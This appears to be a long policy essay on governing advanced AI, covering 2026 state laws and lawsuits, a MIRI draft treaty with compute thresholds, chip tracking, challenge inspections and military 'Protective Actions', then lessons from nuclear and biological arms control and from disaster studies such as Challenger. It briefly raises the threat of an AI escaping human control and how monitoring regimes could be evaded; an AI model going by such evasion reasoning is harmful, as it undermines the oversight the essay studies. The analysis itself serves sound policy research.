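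California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026) reports the state's claim that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The suit came four months after the break-in and could take years. If California wins, though, the court may have to say what safeguards would have been adequate. That would help create the standard of due care that Varian's analysis supports, and every developer could then be held to it.

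| Law or body | Status in December 2026 | Steps it mainly supplies |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Information, with small penalties |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Faster information, and revision by a regulator |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts January 2027, audits from 2028 | Independent checks |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | All five, for models on the European market |
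| UK AI Security Institute | Operating | Independent checks |
| California's suit against OpenAI | Filed in November | A cost after the harm |

With so many bodies involved, each can assume that another is dealing with a problem. A developer's confidential report might go to an emergency office in California and a financial regulator in New York, while British testers hold the only independent evidence. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states use an existing platform for financial regulators to share these reports securely. This would reduce the chance that a warning reaches only the wrong office. But it would not settle who has to act on the warning, and each office could feel less responsible if more of them received it. States would also need to name a lead regulator for each developer and set a deadline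 for that regulator to respond.

### Federal law after the elections

A federal law could give one regulator that responsibility for the whole country. The Democrats' wide victory in both houses of Congress in November 2026 made such a law more likely. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026) expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, but Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) finds that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also reports that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well, which weakens the fear that the industry can buy the rules it wants.

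President Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house. So the first change in 2027 will probably come from hearings and subpoenas, which could give Congress better information about what developers are doing.

A federal law could also weaken the country's rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and Pozza and colleagues note that the Trump administration wants one national law instead of differing state laws. The bill the president is most likely to sign might therefore replace the state laws with something milder. Democratic majorities can now block such a bill, which may be easier than passing a strong one.

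### A ban run by the United States and China

No American law can stop a training run in China. The most detailed proposal for stopping one is the draft agreement that four MIRI researchers published in November 2025. It is meant to include every country eventually, but control rests with an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China and acts only by consensus. A technical body under the council writes the detailed rules. Its director can change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. This is a sensible way to avoid delay without letting one person make a permanent decision.

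The draft sets much lower limits than any present law:

| Size of training run, in operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from exceptions such as medical technology |

A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models. The main ban starts at a hundredth of the training size at which California first requires paperwork. By 2025, some released models already exceeded the main limit, including DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The researchers chose a low limit because nobody knows what size is dangerous and because better methods will make small training runs more powerful.

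To enforce these limits, inspectors have to know where the chips are. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Owners could keep their chips and go on running existing models. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster would not be much use for a banned training run.

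Large data centres are easy to find because of their size and electricity use. The researchers think intelligence services could probably locate clusters of 10,000 chips, but may find it quite difficult to locate clusters of fewer than 100. A table in their appendix allows until the second year to register clusters of 16 chips, which is hard to reconcile with the 120-day deadline. New chips are easier to track, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce them. Taiwan could accept inspections without formally joining the treaty, as it already does for nuclear material.

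### Limits on research

Controlling chips is not enough if researchers keep finding more efficient training methods. With efficiency tripling each year, in about four years a training run at the limit of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations today. The draft therefore restricts research on more efficient training of general-purpose AI, on training spread across many sites, and on better AI chips. It allows work on specific applications such as drug discovery.

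Each government would punish banned research at home. To check on one another, the United States and China would interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers could obtain asylum abroad. The researchers behind the plan estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to frontier development, so monitoring them may be feasible. A few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

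These powers would be easy to abuse. A government could use its list of AI researchers to harass critics, or call inconvenient work dangerous. The MIRI researchers reply that superintelligence would be worse for freedom, because it could give one to ten people unrivalled power. This is a strong reason to prefer the agreement to a race that ends that way, but the monitoring could still do harm. The researchers suggest narrow powers and public reporting as safeguards. The limits on research also protect privacy, because more efficient methods could eventually make home computers dangerous, and inspectors would then have to monitor them or give up.

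### Inspection, force and withdrawal

A country that suspects cheating can request a challenge inspection, and the accused country must open the site within 24 hours of the council's approval. The draft allows up to 20 such inspections a year in each country. But because the council needs consensus, the United States and China could apparently each veto an inspection of their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for the draft, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it. A similar rule would not work with only two members, so the council would have to expand or give up the veto for challenge inspections.

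The researchers partly make up for this by having the United States and China each run a separate verification effort with its own intelligence services. Refusing an inspection would itself make the other side suspicious. Any member with credible evidence could then take "Protective Actions" without the council's prior approval. Under the draft, members are to try sanctions first if there is time, but they may launch cyberattacks, seize chips and, as a last resort, carry out military strikes. The member must explain the action publicly and stop once the danger has passed. The council reviews the action afterwards, though a council member could presumably block a finding against itself. Smaller countries would therefore be subject to inspections, while the United States and China would still rely partly on deterring each other.

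Other countries would have little time to respond if a major power openly broke the agreement. At the speed the researchers assume, a facility with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. Waiting for an explanation and then an inspection could take six of those days. The researchers considered destroying the chips, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but they preferred to keep the benefits of existing AI. The draft requires a country that withdraws to give 12 months' notice and to remove or disable its large chip clusters. A country that leaves in order to race has no reason to comply, so the rule mostly establishes when the others may respond.

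Countries that never join pose a similar problem. The researchers estimate that an American pause alone might gain six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without wider enforcement might gain a couple of years. The main incentive for other countries to join is access to chips, which members could not normally sell to outsiders. That should work on most countries, because so few companies make the chips. Members also promise not to retaliate against justified Protective Actions, but outsiders have made no such promise, and striking a nuclear-armed outsider could start the kind of war the agreement is meant to prevent.

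The researchers admit that neither government yet wants this agreement. They describe a gradual path that begins with joint declarations, secure communication channels and tests of verification. Those steps would be useful even if the full ban never followed, because the governments could set one up faster after a frightening incident.

### Three kinds of international control

The draft combines several ideas that other researchers have kept apart. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, compared three international regimes that might restrain even states' military AI. (They also considered domination by one state, which needs no agreement.)

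| Regime | Who may build the most advanced AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation with norms of use | States that already can | Those states can go on racing |
| Verified limits | Nobody above the limit | Great powers must accept intrusive inspection |
| International monopoly | One international organisation | States give up some sovereignty |

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that only non-proliferation has a strong precedent among multilateral arrangements for powerful military technology. Non-proliferation would reduce the number of dangerous developers. In the earlier example, cutting that number from five to two lowers the total risk from 22.6 to 9.8 per cent. But the imagined American training run could continue, because the United States would be one of the permitted developers.

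Verified limits would cover that run, and they are the core of the MIRI draft. Emery-Xu and colleagues know of no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They also point out that inspection can ruin some weapons, since a cyberweapon, unlike a missile, loses most of its value once a rival knows about it. The MIRI researchers hope that fear of losing control of AI will persuade governments to accept limits and inspections anyway, but governments do not yet share that fear.

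A monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring, because inspectors would only have to check that nobody else was building advanced AI, rather than judge many permitted projects. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that many thinkers favoured a monopoly on nuclear weapons early in the nuclear era. They conclude that it is too soon to say which of the three regimes is most feasible for AI.

An international monopoly is a single actor. Many states might create it and vote on its decisions, but one organisation would do all the most dangerous work and, as with Bostrom's singleton, no one outside it would correct it. The MIRI draft might also lead to such a monopoly, since one suggested condition for lifting the ban is a globally monitored AI project. To guard against abuse, each member could have a switch that shuts down the project's chips. But a member that wanted to restart its own project could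 then use its switch to stop everyone else's.

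## What single decisions and treaties achieved in arms control

The idea of an international monopoly dates from 1946, when the United States proposed one for atomic energy and the Soviet Union refused to join. Since then, governments and scientists have tried most of the other approaches that people now suggest for AI, including protest, threats, voluntary restraint and treaties with inspections. A fair way to compare them is by what each act changed by itself and what it needed from other people.

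### The scientists who objected to the bomb

The physicist Leo Szilard helped start the American atomic bomb project in 1939 by drafting a letter for Albert Einstein to send to President Roosevelt. In 1945 he wrote *A Petition to the President of the United States*, which he and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed. It asked President Truman not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless he had published detailed peace terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender.

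Truman never saw the petition. The Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) explains that General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, made it go through official channels and then held it until August. An assistant to Secretary of War Henry Stimson filed it as secret. Most of the project's workers did not know they were building a bomb, so few people could have signed. At Oak Ridge, military officers stopped the petition as a security risk. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, talked a colleague out of circulating it there.

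In June, a committee of seven Chicago scientists under James Franck had tried to reach Stimson directly. *The Franck Report* (1945) proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited area and warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race. It also argued, in a passage quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2011), that even if a race was inevitable, the United States should delay the start to increase its lead. When Franck took the report to Washington, an aide falsely told him that Stimson was away, according to the Nuclear Museum. Franck had to leave it with an assistant, along with a critical covering note by the physicist Arthur Compton.

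Compton, Oppenheimer and two other physicists advised the government on the bomb and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Stimson's advisory committee sided with them on 21 June, according to the online history *The Manhattan Project*. But the government did not follow their recommendation, in the *Science Panel’s Report to the Interim Committee* (1945), to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it. When Truman met Stalin in July, he avoided telling him about it clearly.

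Secrecy made Szilard's and Franck's protests easy to obstruct, but it probably did not decide the outcome. Stimson's committee had recommended using the bomb before Franck finished his report, and the advisers who considered his proposal rejected it. The two scientists could only try to persuade officials who wanted to end the war. By contrast, Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, two Soviet officers who may each have helped to prevent a nuclear war, were in the chain of command.

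People who signed the petition also suffered for it. Groves searched for evidence of wrongdoing by Szilard, and few of the signers could go on working in the weapons industry. Officials later made lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important". Gene Dannen, who published the petition online, thinks the officials used these lists for retaliation.

### Joseph Rotblat and the Pugwash conferences

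Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb. He left at the end of 1944, after learning that Germany had no serious bomb project. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his departure could not influence them. The project employed roughly 130,000 people at its peak and tested a bomb seven months after he left.

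Rotblat achieved more by bringing other scientists together. In July 1955 he chaired the London press conference at which Bertrand Russell presented a manifesto against nuclear war, which Einstein had signed shortly before his death. Blitz notes that Russell and Einstein had disagreed in 1947 about how to deal with the Soviet Union. In 1957, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. Rotblat ran the later conferences until 1973. The participants came as individuals, so they could discuss ideas their governments had not approved and take them home to officials.

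Scientists influenced a Soviet offer in the nuclear test ban talks but not the final treaty. In 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference proposed sealed automatic stations that could detect underground nuclear tests without foreign staff. That December, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered President Kennedy a few such stations, plus two or three inspections a year. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections, and the two sides never agreed on a number. Their Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left underground tests legal. It did not use the stations, because each country could detect the other's above-ground tests from a distance.

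The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a better candidate for a success. From 1964, American scientists argued to Soviet colleagues at Rotblat's Pugwash conferences and similar meetings that missile defences would make the other side build more missiles. The Soviet premier rejected this argument when the American defence secretary made it in 1967, but his government accepted strict limits on missile defences five years later. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives the scientists some of the credit. Their share is hard to measure, since American officials were making the same case and Moscow also wanted to avoid an expensive race. Evangelista adds that Soviet leaders were hard to reach but could change policy quickly once persuaded.

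### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946, a group of experts including Oppenheimer proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work. They thought inspectors alone could not stop states from misusing their own plants. The authority would spread its facilities among several countries, so that no country would gain a large advantage if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in the last stage.

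President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the United Nations. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how Baruch changed it. He wanted to remove the veto on atomic matters, start with a survey of Soviet resources, and punish violators swiftly, possibly by atomic attack. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, its secrecy about its uranium and about its research. Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States gave up anything. The Americans could then have abandoned the plan and kept the information, which would have helped them choose targets.

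The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All countries would destroy their atomic bombs within three months, though only the United States had any, and each government would punish its own violators. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without the Soviet Union.

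Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, though the veto mattered little. If a great power had broken the agreement, the only serious penalty would have been war, and a veto at the United Nations could not have prevented the other powers from fighting.

Even a better negotiator would probably have failed. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it:

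- Stalin had already committed himself to building a bomb.
- Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet facilities to attack.
- The two governments were in conflict over Europe and Iran, and trusted each other less each month.
- Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years, so they saw little need for concessions.

Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the Americans. Groves could impose his estimate partly because he controlled the secret information that others would have needed to challenge it.

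His confidence also came from a secret effort to buy up uranium. In December 1945 he claimed that the United States and its partners controlled 97 per cent of the world's output. He wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had only poor ore and could not process it quickly enough. Plans to control AI through advanced chips could rest on a similar mistake, because more efficient training methods could make worse chips good enough, much as the Soviet Union managed with worse ore.

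Zaidi and Dafoe think international control might have had a chance if the United States and the Soviet Union had been about equally strong, because a deal that treated both alike would have been easier to find. The Baruch Plan mainly needed the consent of the country it put at the greatest disadvantage. Their argument is encouraging for AI, since Chinese developers trail American ones by much less than the Soviet Union trailed the United States on the bomb in 1946.

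### Enforcing an American monopoly

Several US generals favoured protecting the American nuclear monopoly by attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving Moscow an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic strikes on its nuclear facilities.

Bertrand Russell, although a pacifist in most circumstances, also wanted to threaten war. Blitz (2002), in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, argues that Russell aimed to frighten the Soviet Union into accepting international control so that no war would be necessary. Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, concludes that Russell did publicly support a form of preventive war. These readings are similar, because such a threat works only if the other side believes that refusal will mean war. The Spectator (1947) doubted that anyone would believe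 it, because a peaceful country would have scruples about using atomic weapons.

The American government never tried the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the public was tired of war and that the military lacked the means. The United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 a year later, and its planners did not know enough about Soviet facilities to choose good targets. They also thought the Soviet army could occupy much of Europe for at least a year. Some officials had moral objections. Others saw no hurry, and many were so sure of the American lead that they opposed even a programme to detect Soviet tests.

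Part of this restraint therefore came from ignorance. Zaidi and Dafoe think that better intelligence and greater alarm could have made a strike a realistic option. A government watching a rival approach superintelligence might have both.

The episode is also evidence against the US National Project and similar plans. For four years the United States alone had the most powerful weapon in the world, and it could not use that lead to stop the Soviet Union from catching up. Supporters can reply that a superintelligence would be far more useful than 50 bombs, and they may be right, but the atomic monopoly is not a precedent for turning a technical lead into control.

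### Nixon gives up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. This decision alone ended a large weapons programme. Nixon did not need any other country's agreement, and the military destroyed its stockpile over the next few years.

Biological weapons were fairly easy to give up. Nixon's advisers doubted their military value, since germs act slowly and unpredictably and can infect the side that releases them, and the United States could deter attacks with nuclear weapons instead. They also worried that poorer countries would learn from American research how to kill large numbers of people cheaply. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had made this case to his former colleague Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. Unlike Szilard, Meselson could reach an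 official who wanted his advice, and his proposal required the government to give up little.

Nixon's decision also helped produce a treaty. Britain had proposed a ban on biological weapons alone, and in 1971 the Soviet Union stopped insisting that the ban cover chemical weapons too. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. It prohibits countries from developing, making or storing these weapons but provides no inspectors. A country that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

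The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. From 1973 it built a network of supposedly civilian institutes, called Biopreparat, which worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the plant. Western governments did not learn the programme's scale until the director of one institute, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

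Inspections might also have helped the honest side, since Nixon had given up the weapons but had no way to prove it. In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), Ken Alibek, the deputy head of Biopreparat, recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. A visit to former American weapons sites in December 1991 convinced him that they were not.

Countries later negotiated for years over a system of inspections, which the United States rejected in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would miss determined cheats and could expose drug companies' commercial secrets. AI companies could raise the same objection about secrets, with some justification, because an inspector who sees how a company trains its models could pass the method to a competitor.

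### The cuts of 1991

President George H. W. Bush also acted without waiting for a treaty. On 27 September 1991, five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, he announced that the United States would destroy all its land-based short-range nuclear weapons. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battles on land or at sea, from its surface ships and attack submarines. He invited the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, to do the same, and Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. By comparison, the two countries had taken nine years to negotiate START, their treaty on long-range weapons.

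The speed mattered because the Soviet Union was falling apart, and Bush feared that somebody might steal or seize its weapons. By May 1992 the tactical weapons in the other republics were back in Russia. Bush also risked little, because the American army had much less use for short-range weapons after the collapse of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance in eastern Europe. The withdrawal would have made sense even if Gorbachev had done nothing, and his reply made the benefit much larger.

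No inspector checked the destruction of these warheads, and neither promise was legally binding. Each country could see some of the other's changes, such as empty storage sites. But outside estimates of the Soviet tactical stockpile in 1991 ranged from about 12,000 warheads to almost 22,000, so outsiders could not calculate what share the Russians later destroyed.

Only some of the cuts lasted. The American army never got its nuclear weapons back, and the navy went without tactical ones for decades, but the United States has since begun developing a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines. American officials have accused Russia of failing to complete its share of the cuts. Russia probably still has between 1,000 and 2,000 tactical warheads, far fewer than in 1991 but many more than the United States.

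### Inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they are not diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to work towards disarmament.

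In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there would be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. There are nine today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is not the only reason, since many countries did not want a bomb, and American protection and pressure persuaded others, including South Korea, not to build one. But without the treaty's inspections, a country that chose not to build a bomb would have had much less assurance that its neighbours were not building one either.

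The inspectors' record also shows how a treaty can improve. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited the sites it had declared. After the war exposed the programme, the agency's members agreed in 1997 on stronger inspection rules, which countries can choose to accept. No comparable correction followed the exposure of the Soviet biological programme.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop North Korea from building a bomb. In 1992 inspectors found that the country's account of its plutonium did not match their measurements. The inspections had worked, but other governments could not agree on a way to stop the programme. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

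The treaty's inspections fall mainly on countries without nuclear weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that great powers have not accepted anything as intrusive, so a similar treaty for AI would probably leave the United States and China largely unrestrained.

### The end of New START

The great powers have accepted limited checks on one another. New START, which took effect in 2011, restricted the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each, as counted under the treaty's rules. Each country could carry out up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory, and the two regularly exchanged data about their missiles and bombers.

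The United States and Russia suspended inspections under the New START treaty in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia later refused to resume them. In 2023, during its war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty but promised to respect its limits. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two countries had used in 2021, so it expired on 5 February 2026.

Nothing has replaced New START. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. President Putin had offered to keep to the old limits for a year if the United States did too. When the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026) reported that Washington had turned down his offer because it wanted a better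 agreement that included China.

Mamrov (2026), in *Гатилов*, a report for Russian state television, wrote that a Russian diplomat blamed the United States for the treaty's end and said it was ready to return stored warheads to service. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, reported that the Kremlin complained in late September that talks should have started "yesterday". These accounts are mostly Russian, but all agree that negotiations had not begun.

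The presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks. Putin said nobody would have to comply with the declaration. China has long refused three-way cuts, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries'. President Trump said he and Xi Jinping had agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI.

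| Measure | Time needed to agree | Outside checks | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nixon's renunciation | None | None | It bound only the United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Under three years | None | The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
| Cuts of 1991 | Eight days | None on tactical warheads | Russia kept many warheads |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | About three years | Inspectors, mainly in countries without the bomb | North Korea left |
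| New START | About a year | Up to 18 inspections a year | It expired without a replacement |

Leaders who could act on their own authority produced the two fastest measures, which achieved the most where the leader already controlled the weapons. Inspections took longer to arrange, though New START was fairly quick because its negotiators could build on the methods of the earlier START treaty. AI has no such tested methods yet, which strengthens the case for the early verification tests that MIRI's researchers suggest.

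### Where AI differs from weapons

Treaties on nuclear weapons can tolerate a little cheating. A country that secretly added 50 warheads to the 1,550 allowed by New START would have increased its force by 3 per cent, and its rival could still have retaliated. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that more nuclear weapons add little once a country can survive a first strike and hit back, whereas AI has no obvious point at which further progress stops being useful. A single hidden project could defeat an AI agreement, so such an agreement may need stricter inspections than any the great powers have accepted for nuclear weapons.

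AI training also changes faster than nuclear weapons do. A warhead limit meant much the same in 2021 as in 2011. At the rate of progress that MIRI's draft treaty assumes, a training run at a fixed compute limit would, after ten years, be as effective as a run with about 59,000 times as much compute at the start. That trend may not last, but even much slower progress would make a fixed limit useless within a period as long as New START's lifetime.

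Governments owned the nuclear weapons and the factories that made them, so Bush could order thousands of warheads out of service. Private companies build the leading AI models, and ordinary people use them every day. A president who gave up military AI would leave most of the industry untouched. Closing the whole industry would do far more economic damage than Nixon did by closing some laboratories.

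Military and civilian AI are also hard to tell apart. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that this puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because inspectors would have to see both military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military systems recognisable, for example through distinct hardware or watermarks that others can verify. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to markets. This could make limits on military AI easier to check, but it would not reduce the risk of a civilian research model escaping human control.

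Chips are the best reason to think inspection could work. Algorithms and data, the other main inputs to AI, are easy to copy and steal, as Emery-Xu and colleagues note, but inspectors can count chips much as they count missiles. Biological weapons had no comparable input to count, since a fermenter that grows anthrax can also make vaccines. Counting chips would not show how they were being used, so inspectors would also need some access to the computers.

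A frightening demonstration might make governments more willing to accept international controls on AI. Zaidi and Dafoe think the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki helped proposals for international control of nuclear weapons win serious support in 1946, but no agreement followed, and AI has not yet caused harm on anything like that scale. The record of biological weapons is even more discouraging because these weapons, like a misaligned AI, can harm their owners. After anthrax killed people in Sverdlovsk, Soviet leaders hid the cause and continued their biological weapons programme for at least another decade.

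## What research on disasters says about warnings and safeguards

Deliberate concealment like that at Sverdlovsk is unusual in the disasters sociologists have studied. More often, several people each knew part of what was wrong, and nobody put the parts together until an official inquiry afterwards. Anyone who plans to rely on one alert person to stop a dangerous AI project has to explain how that person would learn enough in time.

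### Warnings in pieces

The British sociologist Barry Turner read 84 official accident reports for his book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He found that disasters usually followed an incubation period, often several years long, in which events that contradicted people's beliefs about a hazard accumulated without anyone recognizing the events' significance.

In one of his cases, an express train hit a road transporter at Hixon in Staffordshire in January 1968, killing eleven people. The transporter was carrying a 120-ton transformer over an automatic level crossing. It needed about a minute to cross, but the crossing gave only 24 seconds' warning of a train. Drivers of slow loads were required to telephone the signalman before crossing, but neither the crew nor their police escort did so. The haulage company had had a narrow escape at a similar crossing fourteen months earlier and had written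 to British Rail, which dismissed the letter. Knowledge of the danger was split between British Rail, which knew how little warning the crossings gave, and the hauliers, who knew how slow their vehicles were.

Turner noticed that organisations tend to dismiss warnings from outsiders, assuming that outsiders know less about the hazard. Council officials in Aberfan had complained to the National Coal Board about a heap of mine waste above the village school three years before the heap slid down in 1966 and killed 116 children and 28 adults. Turner also described "decoy" problems, in which people deal with an obvious hazard, feel reassured and overlook a worse one.

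If Turner is right, someone trying to prevent a disaster needs facts from people in other departments or companies who don't realise those facts matter. A shared log of incidents may therefore help more than one person acting bravely alone.

Inquiries also make warnings look clearer than they were, because investigators start from the accident and work backwards. Suppose a company receives 1,000 reports of odd events a year, and one of them points to a disaster. A reviewer who catches 90 per cent of real warnings and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest will raise about 50 false alarms a year. An employee who demanded a halt for every flagged report would soon lose credibility.

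### Accidents that nobody can design out

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents would happen even if everyone communicated well. His main example was the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Another instrument indicated that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted.

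Perrow blamed two properties of the plant. It was complex, meaning its parts could interact in ways the designers had not foreseen and the operators could not see. It was also tightly coupled, meaning one failure led to the next before anyone could step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a problem in one department can usually wait a few days. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow expected a system with both properties to have a serious accident now and then, however well people ran it. Extra safety devices might not help, because they add more parts that can interact. He also thought such systems were hard to manage because their complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while their tight coupling requires the same people to follow central orders at once.

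The operators at Three Mile Island were best placed to save the plant, but their intervention caused much of the damage. Someone who intervenes alone to stop an AI system they only partly understand could make the same kind of mistake.

Perrow's theory is hard to test, because almost any accident looks complex afterwards. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, argued in 2001 that even Three Mile Island does not fit it well. The same type of valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, and the operators there had also cut back the cooling. Bert Dunn, an engineer at the reactor manufacturer, wrote in February 1978 that operators needed new instructions, but his advice stalled inside the company and never reached Three Mile Island. This history looks much more like Turner's incubation period than like an accident nobody could have prevented.

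AI research is complex in Perrow's sense, especially when thousands of agents run at once. But it is less tightly coupled than a reactor, which keeps producing heat after it shuts down. A company can usually halt a training run and lose only time and money, as OpenAI's pauses showed. So there is normally time to intervene, provided somebody notices the problem while the company still controls the system.

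### The O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters, which the company Morton Thiokol made for NASA, the American space agency. Each joint relied on two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, to keep the gas in. Engineers had seen trouble with these joints for nine years:

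| Date | What engineers saw | How they and NASA judged it |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | In tests, the joint opened slightly under pressure instead of tightening | The rings would still seal it |
| November 1981 | Gas eroded a primary ring on the second shuttle flight | Tests showed that a ring could survive more erosion than this |
| 1984 | Erosion on several flights | An acceptable risk, within past experience |
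| January 1985 | Soot behind a primary ring after the coldest launch so far, with the joint at 12°C | Cold might matter, but the risk was still acceptable |
| April 1985 | Gas burned through a primary ring and damaged its backup | NASA put a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for each later flight |

Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had inspected the sooty joint. In July 1985 he warned his managers in a memo that a failure could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". Thiokol set up a team to work on the seals, but he complained that the team could not get the people and materials it needed.

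On the evening before the launch, with temperatures forecast to fall well below freezing, 34 engineers and managers at three sites discussed the joints by telephone. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 12°C, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. NASA's side pointed out that gas had got past a ring on a warm day, at 24°C. Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the discussion lasted about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through their evidence again and stopped when they saw they were getting nowhere. A senior manager then told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers approved the launch, and none of the engineers had a vote.

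The engineers had better evidence than they realised. That night the two sides compared only the flights with damaged rings, which made temperature look unimportant. The presidential commission added the undamaged flights. All four launches with joints at about 17°C or colder had damaged rings, compared with three of the twenty warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300.

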